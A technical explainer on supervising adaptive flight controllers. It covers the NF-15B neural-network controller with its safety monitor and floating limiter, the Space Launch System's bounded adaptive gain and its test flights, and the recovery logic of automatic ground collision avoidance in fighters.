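Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that a single channel kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk because it had no second copy for comparison. The engineers' worst case was a hardover, in which a faulty command moves quickly to an extreme and stays there. The four-channel computers limited the network's commands, and the conventional control laws served as the backup controller, much as in a Simplex architecture.

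### How the network changed the commands

As in the X-15-3, the pilot's stick movement first went through a reference model. The next step was dynamic inversion, which uses a simplified model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control surface positions. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, write the model as

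$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = B^{-1}(\dot{x}_c - Ax).$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's state, $u$ the surface positions and $\dot{x}_c$ the commanded acceleration. $Ax$ is what the aircraft would do with its surfaces in neutral, and $Bu$ is what the surfaces add.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot's command calls for a pitch acceleration of 10 deg/s², and the aircraft on its own would accelerate the other way at 2 deg/s². The surfaces must supply 12 deg/s². If each degree of tail movement supplies 3 deg/s², the controller commands 4°. If one half of the tail is frozen in place, the same 4° supplies only 6 deg/s², and the aircraft accelerates at 4 deg/s² instead of 10. It also starts to roll, because only one side of the tail is moving.

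A feedback controller with fixed gains corrected part of such an error, and three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added further corrections. Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. The pitch network had seven inputs: the pitch command, the present and accumulated pitch errors, the roll and yaw commands, the angle of attack and a constant. Changing the weight on the pitch error had the same effect as changing a feedback gain. The weight on the roll command could cancel unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled.

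The software updated the weights 80 times a second. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule as

$$\dot{W} = -G\,\big(U_{err}\,B_a + L\,|U_{err}|\,W\big),$$

where $W$ is the weights, $B_a$ the inputs and $U_{err}$ the error. $G$ sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the second pulls them back towards zero so that they do not grow too large.

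The engineers limited each weight and added dead zones, which stopped the learning whenever an error was small. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft, so that the network would learn only if something was wrong.

### The safety monitor from West Virginia University

During a test flight, the pilot had to take two risky steps, switching from the conventional control laws to the research ones and then simulating a failure. Napolitano and colleagues at West Virginia University designed a safety monitor to determine when each step was allowed. They cite earlier monitors of this kind on other test aircraft, including the F-16 now known as the X-62A.

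Their monitor is a finite-state machine with three modes. In nominal mode, the conventional control laws fly the aircraft. In research mode, the research control laws fly it with no simulated failure. In simulated failure mode, they fly it while the software holds a control surface in the wrong place. The monitor permits five transitions:

- nominal to research, and back
- research to simulated failure, and back
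- simulated failure straight to nominal.

There is no direct step from nominal to simulated failure, so the research control laws must first work on a healthy aircraft.

The monitor checks nine categories of abnormal condition:

1. failures in the flight controls (apart from the canards and the horizontal tail), engines, electrical system or other aircraft systems
2. failures reported by the research computer
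3. speed or altitude outside the test envelope
4. accelerations, rotation rates, angle of attack or sideslip beyond their limits
5. an unsuitable configuration, such as low fuel, a centre of gravity out of range, or landing gear or flaps in the wrong position
6. failures of the data bus
7. poor tracking of the commanded rotation rates
8. excessive movement of the control surfaces
9. excessive activity in the network, measured by its weights, their rate of change and its outputs.

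The first six categories can be only green or red, while the last three can also be yellow, for caution. To enter research mode, the pilot needs green in categories 1 to 7. In research mode, a yellow flag blocks the simulated failure, and a red flag returns the aircraft to nominal mode. During a simulated failure, a yellow flag cancels the failure but leaves the research control laws active, and a red flag still returns the aircraft to nominal mode.

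For the last three categories, the monitor calculates its limits from the signal's own recent history. With $\bar{x}$ the recent average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the limits are

$$\bar{x} \pm (b\,\sigma + \text{bias}),$$

with a larger $b$ for red than for yellow. A flag goes up only after the signal has crossed a limit several times within a set period. Because a simulated failure causes a large disturbance that would trip the monitor at once, the limits widen temporarily when the failure begins. One weakness of limits like these is that a growing oscillation can also widen them, since it increases $\sigma$.

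Napolitano and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation. In one run, the pilot's demanding inputs moved the control surfaces too much, and the monitor returned the aircraft to nominal mode three times. On the fourth attempt, the pilot reached simulated failure mode, but five seconds later the monitor cancelled the simulated failure and shortly afterwards returned the aircraft to nominal mode.

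The full design was too complicated to validate easily. The researchers had considered 36 signals related to tracking errors and the network, and found none redundant, since any one could be the first to reveal a problem. They still cut the list to six: the tracking error and the network's output on each of the three axes. They argued that careful tuning could recover the lost detection speed but would cause more false alarms.

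The flight software was even simpler. Larson and colleagues describe safety monitors made up of a set of fixed limits on the aircraft's state, much like categories 3 and 4, and a limiter on the network's three outputs. Their description does not include the yellow flags, the statistical limits, or the checks on tracking errors and control surface movement.

### The floating limiter

The pilot chose between two sets of fixed limits. The wider set allowed normal acceleration from −2 g to 5 g, roll rates up to 300° per second, and altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 ft. If the aircraft crossed any limit, the conventional control laws took over.

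These limits could not contain a hardover. In one of Larson and colleagues' simulations, the network suddenly commanded a hard pitch-up. The limits disengaged it at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the network stayed engaged. The limits marked the edge of the safe set, but the aircraft had already left the recoverable set before it reached them. The pilots had also asked that no disengagement change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

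The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which watched the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It had to allow large commands, because a damaged aircraft might need them, while still blocking a hardover. It had four parts:

- Fixed outer bounds disengaged the network immediately if its output crossed them.
- A narrower window inside those bounds let the output move as fast as it liked.
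- The window drifted to stay centred on the output, but only at a limited rate. If the output reached the window's edge, the limiter held it there, so that it could move no faster than the window.
- A persistence counter started when the output reached the edge. If the output stayed there too long, the network disengaged.

While the limiter was restricting the output, it also signaled the network to stop learning, because a restricted output poses the same danger to adaptation as a saturated actuator.

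Larson and colleagues publish settings for a later version of the software. For pitch, after a stabilator has frozen at its trim position and the aircraft has settled, the outer bounds are ±300 deg/s², the window extends 52 deg/s² (taken here as the distance from its centre to each edge), the drift rate is 90 deg/s² per second, and the persistence time is 0.10 s. The network outputs in the table below are invented, and each starts from zero.

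| Network output | Response of the limiter |
|---|---|
| Swings quickly by 20 deg/s² either way | Passes it unchanged |
| Rises steadily by 60 deg/s² each second | The window keeps up, so it passes unchanged until it reaches the outer bound after 5 s |
| Rises steadily by 150 deg/s² each second | It reaches the window's edge after 0.87 s, at 130 deg/s², and the network disengages at 0.97 s |
| Jumps to 250 deg/s² and stays | The limiter passes 52 deg/s², rising to 61, and the network disengages after 0.10 s |
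| Jumps to 400 deg/s² | The network disengages at once |

The network could thus make a large, slow change to rebalance a damaged aircraft, or a small, fast change, but not a large, fast change in one direction. The drift rate also depended on the stage of the test. Before a simulated failure, the pitch window drifted by only 1 deg/s² per second, because the network had little to correct. The rate rose for three seconds after the failure began and then changed again.

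With the floating limiter in place, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, where the aircraft already had a failure, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The engineers repeated each manoeuvre with the hardover inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In a few of these runs, the limiter disengaged the network when nothing was wrong with it, sometimes almost immediately after engagement. The scripted stick movements caused these false disengagements, which stopped when the engineers used recordings of a real pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

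### Why the loads model stayed on the ground

The simulated failures put the control surfaces in unusual positions. Bomben and colleagues give an example in which the left half of the horizontal tail froze 4° from its normal position. The right half moved 3° to restore the balance in pitch, and each aileron moved more than 5° to stop the roll. Part of the aircraft's structure could carry an unusually high load even while the aircraft stayed well within its usual speed and acceleration limits.

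A monitor for structural loads would have addressed this directly. The aircraft's manufacturer had built a model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the airframe. The team tried to run it on the flight control processor, but it needed more memory than the processor had.

Bomben and colleagues later decided that the model would have been unsuitable for use on board anyway. After flights, engineers compared its predictions with measurements from the aircraft and adjusted its limits. On board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight control software. The model's inaccuracy was also less of a problem for engineers, who could check its predictions against measurements, than it would have been for a supervisor that had to act on them within a fraction of a second.

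The team instead used the model before flights and in the control room. It flew only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was within 70% of the design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below that, though a few reached 84% on the ailerons. The ailerons had some protection because their actuators were too weak to break them, but the actuators on the horizontal tail were strong enough to do damage.

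### Fourteen switches and three ways out

The crew needed up to 14 switch and button actions to fly with the network active and a failure selected. They used menus on an existing cockpit display to choose the flight limits, the simulated failure and the version of the network. About 450 combinations were possible, but the team tested and flew only a small subset.

Each selection followed a challenge-and-response procedure. The control room cleared the pilot or flight test engineer to make the selection, the crew member made it and confirmed it aloud, and the control room verified it in the telemetry. Bomben and colleagues say the sequence felt intuitive after enough simulator practice. The pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

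Control room staff could also watch the network's weights change. If the aircraft crossed a fixed limit, that limit turned red on their screens and stayed red until the pilot cycled a switch, so staff could identify the cause even after the aircraft had returned within limits.

This procedure suits an experiment, in which the crew know in advance when the failure will begin, but a pilot whose aircraft has just been damaged would have no time for it. Disengagement was also easier than it would be after real damage, because it cancelled the simulated failure and left the backup controller with an undamaged aircraft. The sudden change could still jolt the aircraft, so the team did not freeze the tail more than 4° from its trim position. The tests therefore leave open Rushby's question about what an aircraft can revert to after serious damage.

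### Handling with and without adaptation

The 2006 flights simulated two kinds of failure. The first affected the canards, which normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. The software simulated the failure by changing a multiplier on this movement from its usual value of 1. At 0 the canards stayed still, and at −0.5 they moved the wrong way. The second froze the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, either at its trim position or 2° or 4° away from it.

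Two pilots flew the handling tests at 20,000 ft and Mach 0.75, first with a healthy aircraft, then with a failure, and then with the failure and the network. They flew in formation with an F-18 and tracked one through a 3 g turn. They kept the formation wider than usual in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. The pilots rated large corrections and fine tracking on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 to 3 is satisfactory (Level 1), 4 to 6 needs improvement (Level 2) and 7 to 9 is worse (Level 3). A second scale, on which higher numbers are also worse, rated the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. The project's target was to improve handling by one full level.

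With the canard multiplier at −0.5, Pilot A's rating for fine tracking in formation improved from 3 to 2 when the network was on, and his oscillation rating improved from 4 to 1. His ratings with the network matched those for the healthy aircraft. Pilot B's rating for fine tracking improved from 4 to 2, but his rating for large corrections worsened from 3 to 4. In the 3 g turn, he found pitch slightly better with the network and roll worse. The failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

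The frozen stabilator gave less encouraging results. These are the ratings in formation flight, in the order large corrections, fine tracking, oscillation:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4 improving to 3 |
| Trim | B | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4 (roll 7), 2 (roll 4) |
| −2° | A | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| −2° | B | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 4 (roll 7), 2 (roll 5) |
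| −4° | A | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| −4° | B | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4 (roll 4), 2 (roll 2) |

Pilot B rated roll separately with the network on, and rated it Level 3 in two of the three cases. In the 3 g turn, Pilot A's rating for large corrections improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator at trim and from 5 to 4 at −4°. Pilot B's ratings at −2° worsened in both pitch and roll, and his rating for fine tracking in pitch went from 2.5 to 6.

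Practice complicates the comparison between flying with and without the network. The first time Pilot A flew with the stabilator frozen at trim, he rated large corrections at 6 and fine tracking at 5. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the network. On a later flight with the same failure, he rated both tasks at 3, still without the network. Bomben and colleagues compare his first ratings to later ones he gave with the network on, and call the change from Level 2 to Level 1 a marked improvement. But his later ratings without the network show the same improvement, so practice explains it better. The pilots had begun to push the stick diagonally, without noticing, to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who have not first practised on smaller failures.

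The floating limiter caused no nuisance activations in normal flying, but it disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. Bosworth reports that very aggressive pilot inputs caused all the safety disengagements. A rapid, sustained manoeuvre can trigger the limiter because it can drive the network's output in one direction, as a hardover does.

### An oscillation inside the limits

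A limiter built to stop hardovers, which are large, sustained commands, gives little protection against a roll oscillation like Pilot B's. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the cause of the oscillation by putting the network weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time.

The largest contributor was a weight in the pitch network that responded to roll commands. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. Setting it to zero in the model restored the normal roll response but increased the pitching. Alternatively, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 would have corrected the roll response with no apparent drawback.

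The dead zone kept the roll network from making that change. Formation flying mostly involves pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold for learning even while the pilot was struggling with the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond but would also have made it more sensitive to unimportant errors.

The network did help in other ways. With the stabilator frozen, a push or pull on the stick produced more roll than pitch. With it frozen at −2°, Pilot A said he no longer felt this coupling when the network was on, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that the network reduced it by about 30%. Pilot A also found the aircraft less sluggish.

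Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that the system needed a lot of tuning to work throughout its envelope, and that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If engineers have to tune an adaptive controller for particular failures, its success in tests of those failures is weak evidence that it can handle others.

### Larger failures and weights that kept moving

Later flights used stronger canard failures, which required more correction from the network. Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to instability in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The relevant gain margin is how far the feedback gain could fall, because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback to fly. The percentages below are converted from his figures in decibels.

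| Canard multiplier | Possible fall in gain, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

At −1.75, which the team flew only without the network, a 7% fall in gain would have made the aircraft unstable. These figures are stronger evidence for adaptation than the pilots' ratings because they do not depend on how well a pilot has learned to compensate. But they cover only one kind of failure, and Bosworth had to treat the changing weights as fixed to calculate the margins with the network on.

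The weights did not reliably settle. At −1.5, the pilot twice performed a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weights kept changing during the second sweep, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely afterwards, but the feedback gain had risen, which reduced the margin against fast oscillations and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. Larson and colleagues cite a proof that the weights and tracking errors remain bounded, but the weights can keep changing within those bounds.

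The network had no measurement of its stability margin. It adapted to reduce tracking errors, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations appeared. Bosworth suggests feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation, or making the reference model less demanding after a failure so that the controller doesn't have to keep raising its gain to match the model.

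## The adaptive gain in the Space Launch System's autopilot

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that launches the Orion crew capsule towards the Moon, has an adaptive controller that is much more limited than the F-15's neural network. On each axis it adjusts a single gain, which can at most halve or double the ordinary autopilot's command, and it lowers that gain when it detects an oscillation. The designers relied on this limit, called bounded authority, instead of a supervisor that would hand over to a backup controller if the adaptation went wrong.

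### Why a large rocket is hard to steer

A large rocket steers by swivelling the engines at its base. Many are aerodynamically unstable, which means that if the nose drifts away from the direction of flight, the air pushes it further. The autopilot has to respond strongly enough to overcome that push. But a long rocket also bends, and its gyroscopes measure the bending along with the rotation. If the autopilot responds too strongly, the engines can swing in time with the bending and make it grow. Sloshing propellant and slow engine actuators cause similar problems.

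The gain therefore has both a minimum and a maximum. Engineers express the margin to each limit in decibels (dB), which are $20\log_{10}$ of the ratio between two gains, so doubling the gain adds 6 dB. Orr and VanZwieten's *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* gives the margins of a typical rocket 30 seconds after liftoff. Its gain could fall by 11 dB, to 28% of the design value, before the autopilot could no longer hold the rocket against aerodynamic forces, and could rise by 6 dB before the rocket began to oscillate at 0.57 Hz. Design rules typically require a margin of at least 6 dB on each side.

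Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, report that the SLS met its stability requirements with little margin. NASA had already begun developing an adaptive element for an earlier rocket, Ares I, to protect against modelling errors. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, list three lost rockets that they think a similar system might have saved. Poor aerodynamic modelling caused the loss of the first Pegasus XL in 1994. A Conestoga launched in 1995 had a wrongly modelled bending frequency, and its autopilot kept swivelling the engines until the hydraulic fluid ran out. A Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid in 1998, after a modelling error led to excessive roll commands.

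The engineers kept the classical autopilot because they knew how to certify it. Rockets had flown successfully with such autopilots for decades, and gain and phase margins describe their stability. A controller with many changing gains would have been hard to assess using those margins. The engineers wanted an adaptive element that did almost nothing on an ordinary flight and whose effect they could read directly as a change in gain.

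### One multiplier on each axis

The classical autopilot looks up its gains for the current stage of flight, filters out bending and calculates a command for each axis. The adaptive element then multiplies the command by $k_T$. When $k_T = 1$, the classical command passes through unchanged. In the version that flew, the multiplier is

$$k_T = H(s)\;\mathrm{sat}_{k_{min}}^{k_{max}}\{1 + K_e y_e - K_s y_s\}.$$

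The signal $y_e$, which grows when the rocket's response departs from that of a reference model, raises the multiplier, and $y_s$, which measures unwanted oscillation, lowers it. $K_e$ and $K_s$ are constants. The function $\mathrm{sat}$ clips the result to the permitted range, whose published limits are 0.5 and 2, and the filter $H(s)$ smooths the changes.

To calculate $y_s$, the software passes the autopilot's command through a filter that keeps only the frequencies of bending, sloshing and actuator oscillation. It then squares the filtered signal and smooths the result. In the 2014 design that Wall and colleagues describe, the software measures the command before multiplying it, so that a change in the multiplier does not register as an oscillation.

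If a simple lag with rate $c$ replaces the filter, and the multiplier is inside its limits, the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\dot{k}_T = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k_T - 1).$$

The last term, called leakage, pulls the multiplier back towards one. In Orr and VanZwieten's original version, leakage alone would have brought a multiplier of 1.5 down to 1.18 in 20 seconds. The MH-96 in the X-15, by contrast, raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate.

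Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error term $K_e y_e$ is 0.4 and there is no oscillation. The multiplier settles at 1.4, which raises the gain by 2.9 dB. If the oscillation term then rises to 1.2, the sum falls to 1 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, and the lower limit holds the multiplier at 0.5. The F-15's floating limiter would disengage the network in a comparable situation, but the SLS adaptation stays engaged at its limit.

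### What 6 dB buys, and what it can cost

If a rocket has a gain margin of exactly 6 dB on each side and its engines are three times as effective as the designers' model predicted, the loop gain is 9.5 dB too high and the classical autopilot is unstable. An adaptive multiplier of 0.5 lowers the gain by 6 dB, which makes the rocket stable again with a margin of 2.5 dB. In principle, the autopilot and the multiplier together can tolerate a gain error of up to 12 dB in either direction.

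In practice the benefit is slightly smaller. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) reports that adaptation added 5 dB of gain margin on average in a detailed SLS simulation. It also reduced phase margin by about 5°, where the design guideline is 30°.

In one simulation of a severe error, Orr and VanZwieten tripled the aerodynamic moment that pushes the nose off course and added a strong wind shear about a minute into the flight. The rocket exceeded its load limit with the classical autopilot alone but survived with adaptation, which raised the multiplier towards 1.5. The error had narrowed the range of stable gains to 5 dB, and the adaptation moved the gain into that range without widening it. At 70 seconds the multiplier was 1.33, which put the gain 2.5 dB above normal, 1.1 dB above the stable minimum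 and 3.9 dB below the maximum. At a multiplier of one, the gain would have been 1.4 dB too low.

If the multiplier went to 2 for no good reason, the same 6 dB would put a rocket with exactly 6 dB of margin on the edge of instability. Stability at every fixed setting also doesn't guarantee stability while the multiplier is changing. A multiplier that moved in step with the rocket's motion could feed an oscillation, much as a child can make a swing go higher by standing and crouching at the right moments, although the swing is stable in both positions.

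VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall calculated how far the gain could vary over time without destabilising the rocket, assuming the worst possible variation. On a simplified model, the permitted range was no wider than the range for fixed gains, apart from a discrepancy late in the flight that they attribute to numerical problems. They recommend tightening the gain's limits if later calculations show that the rocket lacks the margin for them.

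### When the adaptation runs

In Orr and VanZwieten's simulations, the classical autopilot controlled the rocket alone for the first 10 seconds, while the rocket cleared the tower and the vibrations from its release died out. The filters that detect oscillation ran from liftoff so they would settle before adaptation began. As of early 2014, NASA had enabled adaptation only for the boost phase, which ends when the solid rocket boosters separate. By the first flight, it had extended adaptation to main engine shutdown.

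The phase of flight thus decides when adaptation is enabled. The multiplier doesn't freeze when its inputs disappear, but drifts back to one.

The multiplier does not scale programmed test inputs, which are small engine movements that help engineers measure how the rocket responds. The adaptation is also much less sensitive while these inputs run, which reduced the added gain margin in simulation to as little as 2.8 dB.

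### A fighter flying like a rocket

By 2013 the adaptive element was the only part of the SLS autopilot that had not flown. NASA tested it on an F/A-18 fighter, using dynamic inversion to make the fighter respond like a simulated rocket. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by Hanson, Miller and colleagues, describes the set-up. The fighter ran the prototype SLS software for pitch only. Its tail reproduced the effects of engine commands, sloshing and wind, and its ailerons reproduced the rocket's bending.

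The F/A-18 began each run with its nose about 35° above the horizon and lowered it by 0.75° per second, close to the rocket's average rate before booster separation. A run lasted about 70 seconds, far longer than the aircraft could have sustained a rocket's vertical climb. The team flew 95 such trajectories. In separate tests, the team made one of the F/A-18's own structural vibrations unstable, and the adaptive element suppressed it.

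Unlike the rocket, the test aircraft had a supervisor that disengaged the research software if the simulated rocket's tip bent by more than 5 ft, or if the product of dynamic pressure and angle of attack, a measure of load, exceeded 8,500 deg·lb/ft². VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues (2014) report in *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* that the aircraft could also detect failures and revert automatically to a fail-safe mode, and that its test pilot could recover it from unusual attitudes.

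Hanson and colleagues compared the automatic runs with runs that a pilot steered. The table shows five of their failure cases under automatic control.

| Simulated failure | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|
| Two actuators go hard over at different times | Completed | Closer tracking |
| Two actuators go hard over together during wind shear | Load limit exceeded | Load limit not exceeded |
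| Gain too high, with sloshing | Stable | Stable |
| Gain too high, with unstable bending | Bending limit exceeded | Bending limit exceeded much later |
| Gain too high, with unstable rotation | Load limit exceeded | Multiplier repeatedly falls and recovers |

In the last case, the oscillation weakens when the multiplier falls, but leakage then moves the multiplier back towards one and the oscillation returns. The designers accept a small repeating oscillation as long as it doesn't damage the rocket. The bending case shows that adaptation may only delay a loss.

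### Why the pilots made it worse

NASA was considering a manual steering mode for the SLS after booster separation, but had no official design. Two test pilots tried a prototype on 25 of the F/A-18 runs. They commanded the pitch rate with the stick and followed a needle that showed the error in pitch angle.

Even with no simulated failure, adaptation increased the pilot's workload in three of four comparisons, and in those three the rating for pilot-induced oscillation stayed the same or got worse. Moderately vigorous stick movements contained frequencies that the software treated as unwanted oscillation, so it lowered the multiplier. The simulated rocket then responded less to the stick, so the pilot moved the stick more, and the software lowered the multiplier further.

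On one run with wind shear and two failed actuators, the multiplier swung between 0.5 and 2, and Pilot A reported oscillations that seemed to be growing. When he repeated the run without trying to control the error tightly, the swings stopped. Hanson and colleagues doubt that pilots could rely on this technique, because a crew would probably steer manually only after a failure, when people tend to make larger corrections.

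Adaptation helped the pilots in some cases. Pilot B completed a run with it, but without it he set off a growing slosh that exceeded the load limit after about 48 seconds. The researchers still advise against combining adaptation with manual steering unless NASA changes the design. They suggest filtering the pilot's commands, making the stick stiffer when it moves quickly, or changing how the software detects oscillation.

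These results qualify Orr and VanZwieten's claim that their design eliminates the failure modes of the X-15's MH-96 system. Digital filters do avoid the electrical saturation that hid the X-15's oscillation. But frequent pilot inputs could also lower the MH-96's gain, and the SLS design has the same problem because it too treats activity in a band of frequencies as a sign of instability.

### Artemis I and Artemis II

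The adaptive element was active on Artemis I, the uncrewed first flight of the SLS, in November 2022. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues report that the multiplier generally stayed within 10% of one, a change of less than 1 dB. It moved further in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust could differ. The engineers had expected this movement, which was well within the range of their simulations.

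The rocket was also more active in roll than the engineers had predicted, and so was the multiplier. Their later analysis pointed to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. According to *Gimbal Bearing Friction in the SLS Core Stage Thrust Vector Control System*, NASA's control engineers had long considered this friction negligible, partly because the Space Shuttle had flown with the same kind of bearing without apparent trouble. When the engineers added friction to their models, the simulated roll activity increased.

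Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptation does little on a normal flight, but almost no evidence that it can save a failing rocket, because the classical autopilot was already controlling the rocket adequately.

Artemis II launched four astronauts on an SLS on 1 April 2026 (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Update*, 2026). The core stage shut down and separated as planned after about eight and a half minutes (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*, 2026). It is unclear from public documents whether the adaptive element was active, but it probably was, since it had been part of the standard SLS autopilot since 2012 and had worked on the previous flight. The normal ascent doesn't settle this, because the rocket would have flown much the same way without the adaptive element.

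### What bounded authority leaves unprotected

The limits guarantee that, whatever the adaptation does, each axis receives between half and twice the classical command, in the same direction. Engineers don't have to calculate a recoverable set or detect a fault in time to switch controllers, and there is no sudden handover. But the rocket is safe only if it remains stable throughout the permitted range of gains, which the limits don't guarantee. A failure may have used up the margin that the designers set aside for this.

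The mathematical proof of stability is also incomplete. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall's proof covers the error and leakage terms in a modified version of the algorithm, and NASA later adopted specific changes they recommended. The proof omits the term that lowers the gain when it detects oscillation, the same term that misread the pilots' inputs. NASA analysed that term with approximate methods and tested the whole system in 48 simulated stress cases, some designed to find failures it could not recover from. The authors acknowledge that there could be other such failures they have not identified.

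The multiplier cannot correct some failures. If an aerodynamic error raises the minimum gain above the maximum that the bending allows, no setting will stabilise the rocket. If the engines have already swivelled as far as they can, a larger command has no effect. If the sensors are wrong, the multiplier only changes how strongly the autopilot responds to false data. The classical autopilot cannot serve as a backup in these cases because the adaptation only scales its command. A crew would have to abort the launch, and Orr and VanZwieten hope that adaptation could delay the loss of the rocket long enough to improve the crew's chances of survival.

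## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear, and returns control to the pilot. It supervises a human pilot, and no part of it learns. Hobbs and colleagues use it as a running example because run-time assurance for learned controllers follows the same pattern. Auto GCAS has been in service for years, unlike the experimental systems on the X-15 and the F-15.

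### Why a warning is not enough

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be distracted, disoriented, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain.

Warning systems only help pilots who can respond. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. A voice warning called "altitude", then "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.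 According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

The student could not have recovered in time without the automatic system. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds for this kind of incapacitation, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery. At the rate he was falling, the student would have lost more than 10,000 ft in the first 12 seconds.

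### One cycle of the system

Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a stored terrain database and adds a safety buffer.
4. If the path clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps control and the cycle starts again. If it does not, the autopilot takes over.
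5. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. As soon as the computer determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The recoverable set $R$ depends here on the terrain ahead, so engineers could not calculate it before flight. Once the backup takes control, it keeps control until the aircraft is on a safe course.

The F-16 uses the same manoeuvre in every emergency, even when a turn would lose less height. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify and quicker to simulate, and pilots know it from training. This approach suits fighters because they climb well. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes work on open-source versions, explains that slower, less powerful aircraft also need at least two other manoeuvres, climbing turns to the left and right. With several manoeuvres, the supervisor can wait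 until only one of them still works. A related system that prevents fighters from colliding with each other evaluates nine manoeuvres.

### How much height the recovery needs

The height lost in the pull-up determines when the system must act. Suppose that the wings are already level and the aircraft is diving at a constant speed $V$. The load factor $n$ is the lift divided by the weight, so $n = 5$ in a 5 g pull. When the flight path points down at an angle $\theta$, part of the lift, $\cos\theta$ times the weight, only balances gravity. The rest bends the path upwards:

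$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{g\,(n - \cos\theta)}{V}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -V\sin\theta.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle. Adding these up from the initial dive angle $\gamma$ to level flight gives

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}.$$

At 200 m/s (about 390 knots), in a 30° dive with a 5 g pull, this is

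$$\Delta h = \frac{200^2}{9.81}\,\ln\frac{5 - 0.866}{4} \approx 134 \text{ m}.$$

The pull-up takes about 2.6 seconds, but it can't start at once because the aircraft may first have to roll upright, and the lift takes time to build. Meanwhile the aircraft descends at $200 \times \sin 30° = 100$ m/s, so it loses 100 m of altitude for each second of delay, nearly as much as it loses during the pull-up.

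Over flat ground, with a delay $t_d$ and a buffer $b$, the system must therefore act at a height of

$$h_{trip} = V t_d \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1} + b.$$

With a one-second delay and no buffer, the threshold is 234 m, and the aircraft would just scrape the ground. A 50 m buffer raises the threshold to 284 m.

The buffer has to cover errors in the measurements and in the aircraft model. The table shows how much height the same recovery would need with various errors in the prediction. The error sizes are invented.

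| Error | Height needed | Extra height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 234 m | – |
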